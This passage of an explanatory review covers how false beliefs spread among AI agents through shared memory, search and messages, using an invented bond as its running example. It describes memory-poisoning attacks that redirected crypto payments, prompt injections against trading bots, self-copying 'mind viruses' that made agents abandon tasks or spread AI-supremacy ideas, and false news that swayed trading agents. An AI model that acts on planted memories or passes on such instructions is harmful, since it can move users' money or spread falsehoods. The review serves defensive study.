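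Acceptance also depended on which model wrote the promoter's articles. When the small Qwen3-8B promoted a sample of 100 claims to other models, acceptance was 10.0% for Claude Opus 5, 17.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 30.6% for GPT-5.5. When promoters ran the same model as their audience, in the same fully connected network, the rates were 47.2%, 34.0% and 52.3%. The most likely reason is that stronger models write more convincing articles. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to write the promoter's first article for 13 of the 540 claims and Claude Opus 5 for 3, while the other eight models never refused.

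Models accepted plausible claims most often. The four Qwen models accepted 97.8% of ordinary claims, such as a pop group adding a member, and 96.0% of unusual but feasible ones. They accepted even far-fetched claims 83.9% of the time and impossible ones, such as the discovery of the largest prime number, 82.4% of the time. Commerce was among the subjects where false claims were most readily accepted, at 98.1% for the Qwen models, compared with 72.4% for mathematics. The researchers suggest that an invented product doesn't stand out because new products appear all the time.

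A Gemini agent rejected the claim that a largest prime exists by citing Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. No theorem rules out a bond called Corvane, and new bonds appear all the time.

### Why the shape of the network hardly mattered

In one of the three networks, every agent read every other agent's messages. The second was a tree with the promoter at the top, and the third had two separate communities, with the promoter in one of them. For most models, final acceptance differed little between the networks. The largest gap was for Claude Opus 5, whose final acceptance was 47.2% in the fully connected network and 33.7% in the network with two communities.

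The network's shape had more effect on how quickly claims spread. For claims that some agents came to accept only in the second round or later, the researchers recorded when the last agent switched. With the Qwen models, the last switch came after an average of 3.73 rounds in the network with two communities and 5.07 rounds in the fully connected one. Agents with more neighbours may receive more conflicting messages, which could delay a decision.

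Jamshidi's reproduction numbers had suggested that more links help a claim spread, but those agents had no shared store. Here an agent in the community without the promoter could still find the promoter's article. To see how much each source of information contributed, the researchers switched them off in turn, using Qwen3-8B in the fully connected network:

| What the agents could use | Acceptance rate |
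|---|---|
| Search, messages and notes | 84.4% |
| Search and messages | 88.2% |
| Search and notes | 86.0% |
| Search only | 85.0% |
| Messages and notes | 29.8% |
| Messages only | 27.5% |
| Notes only | 6.6% |

Search alone produced as much acceptance as all three routes together, so most of the apparent spread between agents came from five agents reading the same planted articles. A firm that blocked messages between its agents but left them a shared store would have closed the less important route.

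Letting honest agents publish to the web (write-back) also made little difference. Acceptance was 83.1% when they published nothing, only 1.3 points lower. It was 80.4% when they could publish regardless of their stance, so that doubts reached the web too. But the promoter published in every round of all these tests, so the false claim always had support. A single planted article was usually enough to persuade this model. With one false page among ten search results and no discussion, it accepted 88.1% of the claims. With five or more false pages, it accepted at least 98.0%.

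Repetition may matter more in convincing a more cautious model. In one trial with GPT-5.5, an agent found a single article about an invented Xiaomi wristband and answered "uncertain", because no independent source supported the claim. In the next round, its search returned three articles about the wristband, one by the promoter and two by agents that had accepted the claim. The agent then accepted the claim and published another article. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent did much the same with an invented Amazon division, and described two articles repeating the claim as "independent sources".

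The researchers did not switch off write-back for either model, so the 1.3 points may understate its effect on agents that look for a second source. The figure could also overstate the effect, because they instructed honest agents to make their articles convincing, and an ordinary saved note might be less convincing.

With five honest agents, increasing the number of promoters from one to five raised acceptance only slightly, from 84.4% to 88.5%. A single promoter among ten agents still reached 83.4% of the other nine.

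### After the promoter leaves

To test persistence, the researchers withdrew the promoter at round 5 and let the honest agents continue to round 10. At each level of plausibility, acceptance stayed within 0.8 percentage points of its round-5 value, with small changes in both directions. When the promoter stayed active, acceptance rose by at most another 2.6 points.

The researchers ran this test on only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for five further rounds. The promoter's articles stayed on the web, and the agents kept searching for the same claim. Search accounted for most of the acceptance, so the promoter's silence was unlikely to change much. The firm's agents would be in a similar position if a fraudster stopped posting about the Corvane bond. The researchers didn't test what would happen if somebody deleted the articles and left the agents only their notes.

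Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, come closer to addressing that question. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after other agents had argued for the same wrong answer. In half of the group tests, the model answered immediately, while in the other half it first condensed the conversation into a short summary of its conclusions and later answered using only that summary. They then measured how many of the model's originally correct answers had become wrong.

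| Model | Answered immediately | Answered later from its own summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.42% | 2.96% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.45% | 11.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.27% | 34.41% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.26% | 49.40% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.69% | 85.13% |

GPT-5 recovered almost completely once the other agents' arguments were gone. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept most of its false answers, and Llama 3.1-8B got worse. So whether a false belief survives in an agent's notes depends heavily on the model that writes and rereads them.

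In a more elaborate version, the other agents had set roles: one started the false story, another added details, and others agreed, posed as an expert, or doubted at first and then gave in. GPT-5's rate fell from 31.03% to 1.67% in this version. (The second figure does not fit the paper's overall error rate for the same test, 39.33%. GPT-5 got 17.63% of the questions wrong when alone, so a shift of 1.67% could bring the total to only about 19%. The figures in the table do not have this problem.)

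Groups with set roles were most persuasive at six agents. With nine or more, the models made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu and colleagues think the models treated so much coordinated agreement as a reason for doubt. Posting too many glowing reviews of the Corvane bond might likewise make models doubt it, although five promoters among ten agents did not have this effect on Qwen3-8B in the 540-claim experiment.

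### Four countermeasures

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* also tests two precautions that apply from the start and two corrections that begin after round 5. The promoter left at round 5 in every case, and all the agents ran Qwen3-8B:

| Measure | Acceptance rate | Claims that all five honest agents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
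| Reminder to judge independently and assess other sources | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" label on the genuine web pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One article disputing the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Notice from the platform to every honest agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The labels probably failed because the labelled pages did not address the claim. An official page about real smart wristbands does not contradict an article about an invented one. Similarly, labelling the real state bond's fact sheet "official" in the firm's store would do little to counter the Corvane note.

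The disputing article had to compete for one of the three places in each search's results. By the time it appeared, the web could hold up to 30 articles supporting the claim, five by the promoter and as many as 25 by honest agents. Agents that changed their minds published nothing, so no new articles repeated the correction, although more could still repeat the false claim.

The notice avoided this competition because it went straight to every agent. It was also worded more strongly, stating that a review had found the claim false. The researchers had instructed the model that wrote the disputing articles to argue that the promoter's post did not establish the claim, without treating missing evidence as proof that the claim was false. The notice may have been more successful because of its delivery, its authority or its bluntness, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

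Even with the notice, an average of 1.4 of the five honest agents accepted the claim at the end. The notice gave no evidence. Agents that obey such a message could presumably abandon a true belief because of a forged one, but the researchers did not test this.

### How well does the experiment fit a bond?

None of the eight subject areas is finance. The closest is commerce, which consists of claims about companies, food, cars and consumer products. An agent dealing with a real security could look for an entry in a regulator's register or a price on an exchange, but the simulated web had neither.

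At the start it also had no page that contradicted any of the claims, so the researchers had in effect built 540 data voids. They cite the data void around the Apollo-9 wristband in China as a model for their experiment. Claims about an invented bond in a firm's private store would similarly face little contradiction, unlike a false yield for a real bond.

The search queries also favoured the promoter. The agents used the claim itself as their query, which matches pages that repeat it, whereas a retired client is more likely to ask about safe income than about the Corvane bond.

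Agents also risked nothing by choosing "accept". For 260 of the claims, the researchers also asked each honest agent, after the discussion, to recommend three items from the group to which the invented thing supposedly belonged. Between 13.1% and 75.8% of the answers included the invented item, depending on the model and on whether the agent searched again first. For both Claude models, the figure was about 15%, or 13.1% after a new search. These rates are lower than the same models' acceptance rates, so an agent may accept that something exists without recommending it, though the two tests used different sets of claims.

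Finally, every claim in the experiment was false, so an agent that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't measure how often a precaution would make agents reject a real bond.

### Ideas that ask to be copied

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much less alarming conclusion about a related risk, which it describes as real but currently limited. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes the agent holding it pass it on. The researchers work at or with Anthropic, which makes some of the tested models.

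The researchers used a simple form of evolution to create the viruses. A language model wrote candidate messages, the researchers measured how well each one spread, and the model rewrote them to spread better. Some viruses promoted an ideology, from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. Others contained instructions, such as to delete files or to create a text file advertising a cryptocurrency.

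In one test, researchers gave a virus to one of six agents working on a shared software project. A virus about whales led a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents to abandon their coding tasks for a project on whale communication. A virus promoting AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

In the other test, agents met in pairs, talked briefly and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Agents that had copied the virus into the file loaded with their standing instructions infected their next partner in 55% of attempts. Those that had saved it in an ordinary file did so in 17%, and usually failed because they didn't bring the subject up. The Corvane note is in an ordinary file too, but a search for safe bonds will retrieve it without an agent having to mention it.

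Many ideologies also changed as they spread. After several meetings, a message about American dominance had become a remark about the Linux systems the agents ran on. The most durable viruses contained an instruction for each agent to copy the text word for word.

The cryptocurrency advertisement is the virus most like an investment claim, and it spread through most of a chain without persuading any agent that the coin was a good buy. One agent dismissed the tip as noise but kept the file for its idea of a tradition that survives memory loss. A promotion can evidently circulate among agents that do not believe it, and people who read it would not know that the agents passing it on did not believe it.

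The viruses did not always spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the action viruses as self-copying, deleted them from its own instructions and warned its partner. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the virus on. On a simulated social network, the researchers' method produced no successful virus without help from conventional malicious code, and they found no evidence of a very successful one on Moltbook, a real social network for agents. The most effective protection was a short paragraph in an agent's instructions warning of self-spreading thought patterns. It made agents almost totally immune, even when the researchers tried to breed viruses to overcome it.

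### Why a warning stops one and not the other

A short warning nearly eliminated mind viruses, but a reminder to think independently lowered acceptance of the 540 false claims by less than five points. The models may explain part of the difference, since Qwen3-8B is weaker than most of those Papadopoulos and colleagues tested. No one has tested both kinds of falsehood and both warnings on the same model.

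But a mind virus is also easier for an agent to notice than a false investment claim, because it has to include a request to save it and pass it on. An agent can recognise that request without knowing anything about whales or cryptocurrencies, and it loses nothing useful by refusing. The sentence "The Corvane bond pays 9% and has a state guarantee" contains no such request, and the agent passes it on because writing notes and letters is its job. It has the same form as thousands of true sentences that the agent needs for its work, so a warning to distrust such sentences does not identify which one is false.

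The platform notice, which identified the false claim, worked far better than the reminder, but someone had to discover the falsehood before sending the notice.

A general warning can still help if the agent already knows about the subject. Xu and colleagues told models to settle on an answer from their own knowledge first and to justify any change. For GPT-4o, this cut the share of correct answers that the group overturned from 46.0% to 17.8%. However, the measure covers only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, and an agent has no correct answer about the Corvane bond to defend.

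Training a model to resist false stories can also make it resist agents that are right. After Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B only on examples of resisting false stories, a group of agents with set roles overturned 18.2% of its correct answers, down from 99.5%. But the model also went wrong on 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced that figure to 1.1%, while false stories overturned 21.5% of its correct answers.

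### Groups in which nobody lies

The research agent that hallucinated the Corvane bond was not trying to persuade anyone. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied similar groups, in which no agent is instructed to deceive. Three agents debated a question after one, two or all three had read a false passage about it. The questions covered common sense, general knowledge and moral judgment, and the models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

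A false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Groups with one misinformed agent did better because the two agents that had not read the passage outnumbered it. Becker and colleagues tested whether debate itself helped by comparing it with a majority vote among three separate answers from the same model, one of them written after reading the false passage. Debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse.

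When an uninformed agent disagreed with a colleague, it was no more likely to adopt the colleague's answer if that colleague was the misinformed agent. But the misinformed agent disagreed with its colleagues more often than the others did. They adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

When two or three agents had read the false passage, debate instead beat the simple vote by up to 24 points, or 29 when the last speaker's answer counted as the group's. Even with debate, a group whose agents had all read the passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing. The investment firm's agents all search the same store, so they are likely to all be misinformed. Adding a fifth agent would not reduce the error's influence if that agent read the same note.

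Becker and colleagues also found a warning that worked on plausible text. A single sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points in votes among three misinformed agents, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. This warning worked better than the reminder did with the 540 claims. The models were larger and the warning was more specific, but the models could also answer many of the questions without the passage, so they could often still answer when they doubted it. An extra agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote never improved accuracy, perhaps because it spoke after the others had stated their answers.

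These debates used only passages that two of the three models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, had judged to support the intended wrong answer. Such passages misled single agents more than other passages did, so the losses are probably larger than those an average false passage would cause.

### When the truth is somewhere in the group

An invented bond is a hard case because nobody has the facts. But Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *When Truth Is Distributed* that one liar can defeat even a group whose members have all the facts between them. They wrote 120 short stories in which someone moves an object several times, such as a turnip that goes from a pantry to a box, then to a bottle and back to the pantry. Each of five agents saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up.

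In each group of five agents, a key witness had seen the last move. When all five were honest, most of the other members found the right location in 72.50% of runs. When the witness lied about the move, the figure fell to 14.17%. The groups ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. Of the three, Grok-4.5 performed best when every agent was honest and worst when the witness lied. In about half of the failures, the group agreed on the false location, and in the rest it reached no agreement.

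A second witness to the last move told the truth in every run. The other agents mentioned the two accounts about equally often, but in groups with a liar, they came to endorse the liar's account in 70.7% of their statements and the honest one in only 25.4%.

The lie continued to mislead the other agents after the one that told it had left. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness spoke once and then left. The others found the truth in 93 of the 120 stories when the witness gave no information, but in only 37 when it lied. Inventing an extra move did the most damage, while passing off an old but true report as recent did the least. Unlike the agents on the simulated web, these agents had no search tool, so they kept the falsehood in circulation themselves.

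Yan and colleagues then had three observers with no first-hand information join the discussion. Agreements on the false location fell by 90%, but the groups did not find the truth more often and mostly ended undecided. For an agent about to order a bond, ending undecided is much better than making a confident mistake, provided that the firm's software treats "undecided" as a reason not to buy.

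## What happens when the agents advise people or move money?

In most of the experiments so far, an agent that accepted a false claim only gave a wrong verdict or wrote a misleading article. At the investment firm, accepting a false claim can also cost somebody money. How often that happens depends partly on whether the agent has anything to check the claim against.

### A false memory about someone's rent

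In 2026, three students on a Stanford course in reinforcement learning tested a finance assistant that keeps notes about its user, such as the rent and the size of a paycheck. They trained a small model to plant one false note at a time. For each note, the model selected which fact to falsify, how to alter and present it, and what wording would help a search find it. Later, a simulated user asked an ordinary question, such as how much the rent was. Before answering, the assistant, which ran on Qwen2.5-7B, received the five best-matching notes and, in about half of the cases, part of the user's transaction record.

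The students counted an attack as successful only if the assistant's answer gave the false value instead of the true one. The false note was among the five retrieved notes in 96.5% of 600 cases, but the attack succeeded in only 53 of the 600 (8.83%). The success rate was 24% for the paycheck, 19% for the rent, and zero for a subscription price and a budget goal. In one success, a false note presented as a correction led the assistant to give the rent as $1,480 instead of $1,850.

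This is student coursework with one small model and six facts, so the exact rate means little for other assistants. But it is far below the 88.1% of invented claims that Qwen3-8B accepted after finding one false page among ten. The most likely reason is that the assistant could often find the user's true rent elsewhere in its input, whereas no bank record gives the true yield of the Corvane bond. Even a partial transaction record lowered the success rate from 10.7% to 6.8%.

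### Memories that redirect a payment

In *AI Agents in Cryptoland*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with ElizaOS manage more than $25 million in total. ElizaOS stores conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one database and adds parts of this history to the model's input. Anyone who can talk to the agent can therefore write to that database.

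In March 2025, the researchers sent an agent a long message on the chat service Discord. It contained a fake order from a system administrator to send every transfer to one particular address, followed by a made-up conversation in which the agent agreed and redirected another user's payment. The message ended with a question about flowers. The agent answered only that question, but the whole message went into its memory. When a user on X later asked it to send 0.001 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network, to someone else, the agent sent it to the researchers' address. The transfer was on a test network, where the coins have no value.

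The researchers also wrote an instruction directly into the database of an agent for the Cosmos blockchain, and that agent redirected a test transfer too. This second method requires database access, which ordinary users do not have.

ElizaOS was easier to attack when its history contained genuine transfers. If the bot's owner had recently made one, no protective wording in the prompt stopped a malicious request on X. The new request looked routine because a similar transfer had gone through without trouble. *MemoryGraft* exploited the same reliance on precedent with its records of supposed successes.

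*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a later version of the study by Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, reports results from CrAIBench, a benchmark with 166 tasks and 685 attacks. The tasks cover basic blockchain operations, trading, and the votes and digital collectibles of online organisations. The researchers tested four models on the multi-step tasks, putting the same malicious text either in data returned by a tool or in a block presented as a summary of past plans and actions. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four, almost never did what the attacker wanted when the text came from a tool, but did so in 55.1% of cases when the text appeared as a memory.

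The benchmark puts the false memory straight into the model's input, so the 55.1% doesn't account for cases in which an agent would not have stored or retrieved it. The models are also old by now. The comparison between the two positions is more informative than either rate, especially since the researchers made the tool version more persuasive by adding the names of the user and the model.

Telling the agent to ask for confirmation before any transaction worked well against text from tools but poorly against false memories. Patlan and colleagues also tried three programs that detect injected instructions, and the best still missed about half of the false memories. They think such programs look for commands, whereas a false memory resembles something the model has already accepted.

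Further training helped much more. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct on 2,199 examples with false memories and 3,000 ordinary ones. This cut the success rate of attacks from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than before. They tested this only on single-step tasks and only with the general kind of attack covered in training.

Nearly all of this research concerns planted instructions. In the example closest to the Corvane note, the instruction was to buy a token called PHISH instead of ETH because of the user's supposed security policy. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in its memory may still accept a false claim that a bond pays 9%.

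### Trading on false news

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, directly compared injected instructions with false information. Their GPT-4o-mini agent received a stock's prices, technical indicators and news, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold. They added one item to the news and counted the attack as successful if the decision or the number of shares changed. Injected instructions succeeded in 13.8% of cases and false information in 61.7%. The first figure rises to 16.2% if one of the four kinds of instruction, which was about tools the agent did not have, is excluded. In 150 runs with no added item, the decision never changed.

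A trading agent is instructed to act on news such as an arrest, whereas an order to ignore its instructions conflicts with its purpose. Two of the false items, one about a chief executive's arrest and the other about a finance chief who resigned after admitting inflated revenue, changed the decision for all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions.

Wang and Saxena then placed a false item among as many as 240 other headlines, and it still succeeded every time on the three stocks they tested. But the other headlines were general market news and none contradicted the claim, so the test resembles a data void.

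In another test, removing the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to zero. This test used only one stock and five repetitions, so the result is only suggestive. The research agent's note about Corvane has no named source or urgent wording, so a trading agent like this one might ignore it. The risk-checking agent's entry, "state guarantee confirmed in firm records", could then do more harm than the original note because it appears to name a source.

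The effect of false information also depended on what the agent already planned to do. A false panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions to hold but only 12% of decisions to buy. In every matched pair of events, false good news worked better than false bad news. For example, a report of better earnings than expected succeeded in 71% of cases, and a report of worse earnings in 22%. An agent with cash and no shares can buy when the news is good but has nothing to sell when it is bad. An adviser looking for somewhere to put a client's savings is in a similar position.

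Stronger models were not reliably safer. On the five strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases and GPT-4o in 44%, compared with 65.3% for GPT-4o-mini. These tests marked the added item as adversarial, which a real fraudster would not do. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the item carried this mark, but changed it in 46% of cases when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline. Without the mark, the rates for three cheaper models from OpenAI and Google were 60% to 72%. Wang and Saxena had picked the 12 texts for this comparison because they worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so average false news would probably change fewer decisions.

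### Does a team of agents stop the trade?

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents, as the investment firm does. Wang and Saxena tried three arrangements on eight stocks:

| Arrangement | Decisions changed by false information |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 74% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader | 28% |
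| Three analysts report to an agent that combines their views, which reports to a trader | 9% |

At least one agent's output included the false story in every run of all three team arrangements. Where the team resisted the story, the trader received a hedged summary and did not act. In the debates, two rounds of discussion turned the story into an apparent consensus.

The firm's agents are arranged most like those in the third row, but that row's encouraging result may not apply to them. The risk evaluator in the experiment could compare the story with real prices and indicators for a real company, whereas the firm's risk-checking agent has only the research agent's note.

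A team could also score well by trading less. Wang and Saxena checked for this by comparing each team's decisions with those it made without the false item. The ranking stayed the same, with rates of 10%, 31% and 84%. But only one of the eight stocks led to a trade without an attack, so the check could have missed a small difference in caution.

### What the false belief does to the account

An attacker can use false claims to control which way an agent trades, but those trades can still make money if the market moves in their favor. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six stocks, using an account with $10,000 and another $10,000 borrowed. When the agent read false good news every day, the account ended $1,309 better off on average than it did without the attack. Much of this came from a $4,904 gain on one stock, Micron. The account's largest fall from its peak was also 7.9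 percentage points deeper on average, so the agent had taken more risk. Daily false bad news cost the account $309 on average.

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, found a similar mixture of gains and losses when they altered different parts of a trading system. They replayed one month of prices for about 100 large US-listed companies, starting each time with $5,000. Their "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while their "procedural" agent followed a fixed sequence. These are the returns for the month:

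| What the researchers falsified | Adaptive agent, normal | Adaptive agent, attacked | Procedural agent, normal | Procedural agent, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and social media posts | 11.59% | 5.26% | – | 5.83% |
| Saved records of past trades | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Reported current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The adaptive agent earned 7.81% without any news, so false news left it worse off than no news at all. (The paper says that the procedural agent's 5.83% is close to its normal return, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.91% and 0.99% it earned in the other tests.)

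The case in the second row most resembles a contaminated memory. After some trading sessions, the researchers added invented trades, with real prices and plausible times, to the file where the agent kept its positions. The agent treated these as its own past decisions and built on them. Both agents invested badly for the rest of the month without crashing or behaving erratically, so an owner could easily blame a poor strategy.

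The results in the last row come from simple loops. The software kept reporting that the adaptive agent owned none of a certain stock, so the agent kept buying it. Prices rose that month, so the mistake made a profit. The procedural agent kept reading that it still owned shares it had already sold, so it sold them again. Its account allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), which loses money if the price rises. By the end of the month, the agent had lost most of the $5,000.

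In another test, the agent added a false belief of its own to the false prices the researchers gave it. The prices showed Microsoft and Apple falling by about 60%, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on their shares. The next day the false prices recovered, and it sold everything. On the third day, it reasoned as if it still had nine Apple shares, and did nothing.

Both backtests are short, and *TradeTrap* leaves out trading fees. They illustrate how a false belief turns into a series of trades, but they can't be used to estimate the expected loss. A portfolio's return is also an unreliable sign of an attack, since two of the attacks increased it.

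### Could one false belief move a market?

On 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500 had lost an estimated $136 billion in market value, according to figures cited by Wang and Saxena. This is a precedent for a market reacting to a false text before people have checked it. It is less clear how much automated trading contributed, because Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved.

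They argue that agents based on language models could make such episodes more likely, since many of them read the same news and run on the same few models. In their backtest, a false item of good news led one agent to place orders worth about $16,000. If $N$ similar agents responded in the same way, the orders would add up to

$$N \times \$16{,}000$$

or $160 million for 10,000 agents. This can't be compared directly with the $136 billion, which measures a fall in the value of all shares, not the amount that people traded. Wang and Saxena did not simulate a market, and they give no estimate of $N$ or of how large it would have to be.

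Their own results also suggest that agents would not all respond alike. On average, false information changed 34% of decisions about Microsoft and 87% of decisions about Amazon, and its effect varied with what the agent was about to do. Owners also give their agents different holdings and rules. But a false claim can move a price without persuading every agent, particularly outside normal trading hours, when few other people will take the opposite side.

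The Corvane bond does not exist, so it has no market price to move. If the research agent hallucinated it, the trading agent's order would probably fail because nobody has such a bond to sell. The client could still lose out if they sold sound investments to raise the cash, or if the order went to a real security with a similar name. If a fraudster invented the bond, the fraudster could take the client's money. A market-wide reaction would require a false claim about something that many people already own.

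Hansen and Lee (2025), in the Federal Reserve study *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment on herding, with language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals. Traders herd when they ignore their own information and follow the majority. In the experiment, an asset starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. In two versions of the experiment, the models traded on their own signal in 61% and 97% of decisions, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals.

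In the main tests, the models never herded. Hansen and Lee (2026) give an example of why in a later draft of the same study. After other traders had made four purchases and one sale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored those trades and valued the asset at 30 if its own signal was bad. The trading history should have raised that value to 83. When the researchers gave the models guidance on how to maximise profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions in one version of the experiment.

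So the models mostly ignored what other traders did, although BenchForm showed that language models often give in to what other agents *say*. This may be because a purchase comes without an argument. An agent that reads a shared store sees claims and reasons, which the experiment didn't include.

The result does not cover a shared false source. Each trader in the experiment had its own signal, with its own chance of being wrong. If ten traders each follow an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, the probability that all ten are misled is

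$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

or about six in a million. If all ten receive the same signal, the probability is 30%. Agents that faithfully follow their own information would then make the same mistake ten times over, without any of them copying another. Hansen and Lee mention this situation, which economists call "spurious herding", and leave it outside their study, along with the risk that many traders use the same model. Their findings give some reason to expect fewer bubbles driven by imitation, but that reassurance doesn't extend to four agents reading one note.

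Wang and Saxena report that regulators already treat false posts that aim to move a share price as market manipulation, and that US lawmakers have begun to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission how it will supervise trading agents. Rules against manipulation can be used against a fraudster who publishes a false prospectus, but they are of little use when the research agent hallucinated the bond, because nobody set out to deceive the market. The client's complaint would then be about the duties of the firm that chose to run the agents.

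### Has the whole chain ever happened?

On 18 March 2025, the trading bot AIXBT sent an attacker 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* records that the attacker reportedly got into the bot's control panel and queued two fraudulent prompts. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* quotes the bot's maintainer, who called it a "dashboard access hack". Unlike the attacks in the ElizaOS research from the same month, this one did not need a false memory, because the attacker gave the bot orders.

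A larger loss, also caused by an injected instruction, involved two agents, X's chatbot Grok and a trading bot called Bankrbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X that led the agents to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000.

The cases of self-contamination described earlier had the opposite profile, with a hallucination and a memory but no payment:

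| Case | Began with a model's own error | Saved and used later | Involved several agents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen's agent and Claude Mythos | Yes | Yes | No | None reported |
| AI Village's mailing list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Four days of work |
| ElizaOS tests with planted memories | No | Yes | No, but it crossed platforms | Worthless test coins |
| AIXBT | No | Not reported | No | About $106,200 |
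| Grok and Bankrbot | No | Not reported | Yes | $150,000 to $200,000 |

None of the five cases runs from a hallucination through a shared store to a financial loss. AI Village's agents came closest and lacked only a budget and something to buy. Such a case may exist without a public record, because the firm would have little reason to publish it and a client who lost money on a bad recommendation might never learn that it began with an agent's note.

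## Why is the error noticed late?

Some software that flags hallucinations works fairly well on the kind of error the research agent made. It usually looks for answers that change when the model is asked again, or that do not match the text the model retrieved. Both signs disappear once the Corvane note is in the store.

### Asking the same question ten times

A model with no information about a bond has to guess its yield, and its guesses tend to vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) detects hallucinations without an outside database by sampling several answers from the model and measuring how consistent they are.

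Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement in meaning and ignore differences in wording. "It pays 9%" and "The yield is 9 per cent" count as one answer because each implies the other. In the simpler version of their method, the software groups the answers by meaning and calculates

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

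where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. Suppose the research agent answers ten times before the store holds anything about Corvane, and its answers split evenly over five yields. Each group has a share of 0.2, so

$$H = -5\times 0.2\ln 0.2 = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$$

The most that ten answers can score is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. A firm that blocked every answer scoring above 1 would have stopped the note. If the agent saves one of its guesses without this check, later agents no longer have to guess:

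| What the agent has retrieved | Its ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the Corvane bond | 7%, 8%, 9%, 10% and 11%, twice each | 1.61 |
| The false note | 9% every time | 0 |
| The fact sheet for the real state bond | 3.9% every time | 0 |

The false note and the accurate fact sheet get the same score, so the best time to run this test is before the research agent saves its note.

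Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and tasks. On average, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one in 79% of random pairs, compared with about 70% for the best rival method. Most of these tests used models that are now old, such as Llama 2, which answered without retrieved text. The researchers claim success only for "confabulations", wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. They acknowledge that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, so it does not help when a retrieved falsehood makes the model give the same wrong answer each time.

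Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, measured how often a model repeats the same wrong answer when nobody has planted false material. In one example, the model had to name the pharaoh honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer was Seti I, but the search kept returning material about Ramesses II, and the model named Ramesses II five times out of five. Across six sets of questions, all five answers agreed in 59% of the errors made with ordinary vector search, and in 42% of those made with a search through a network of linked facts. Some of these errors had other causes, such as a model's own fixed misconception, so the figures are upper limits for repeated errors caused by the search.

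Agreement between answers can mislead even without a search. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement correlated with accuracy in every test, but only weakly. GPT-4.1 is no longer a current model, and the questions were unusually hard.

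It is not obvious that a detector should report more doubt after an agent reads the Corvane note. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five requirements for measures of uncertainty, and none of the existing methods tested met all five. One requirement is that uncertainty should fall if the retrieved text supports the model's answer. The requirements assume that the retrieved text is true, so by this standard a detector that became more confident after the search returned the note would be working correctly.

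### Checking the answer against the note

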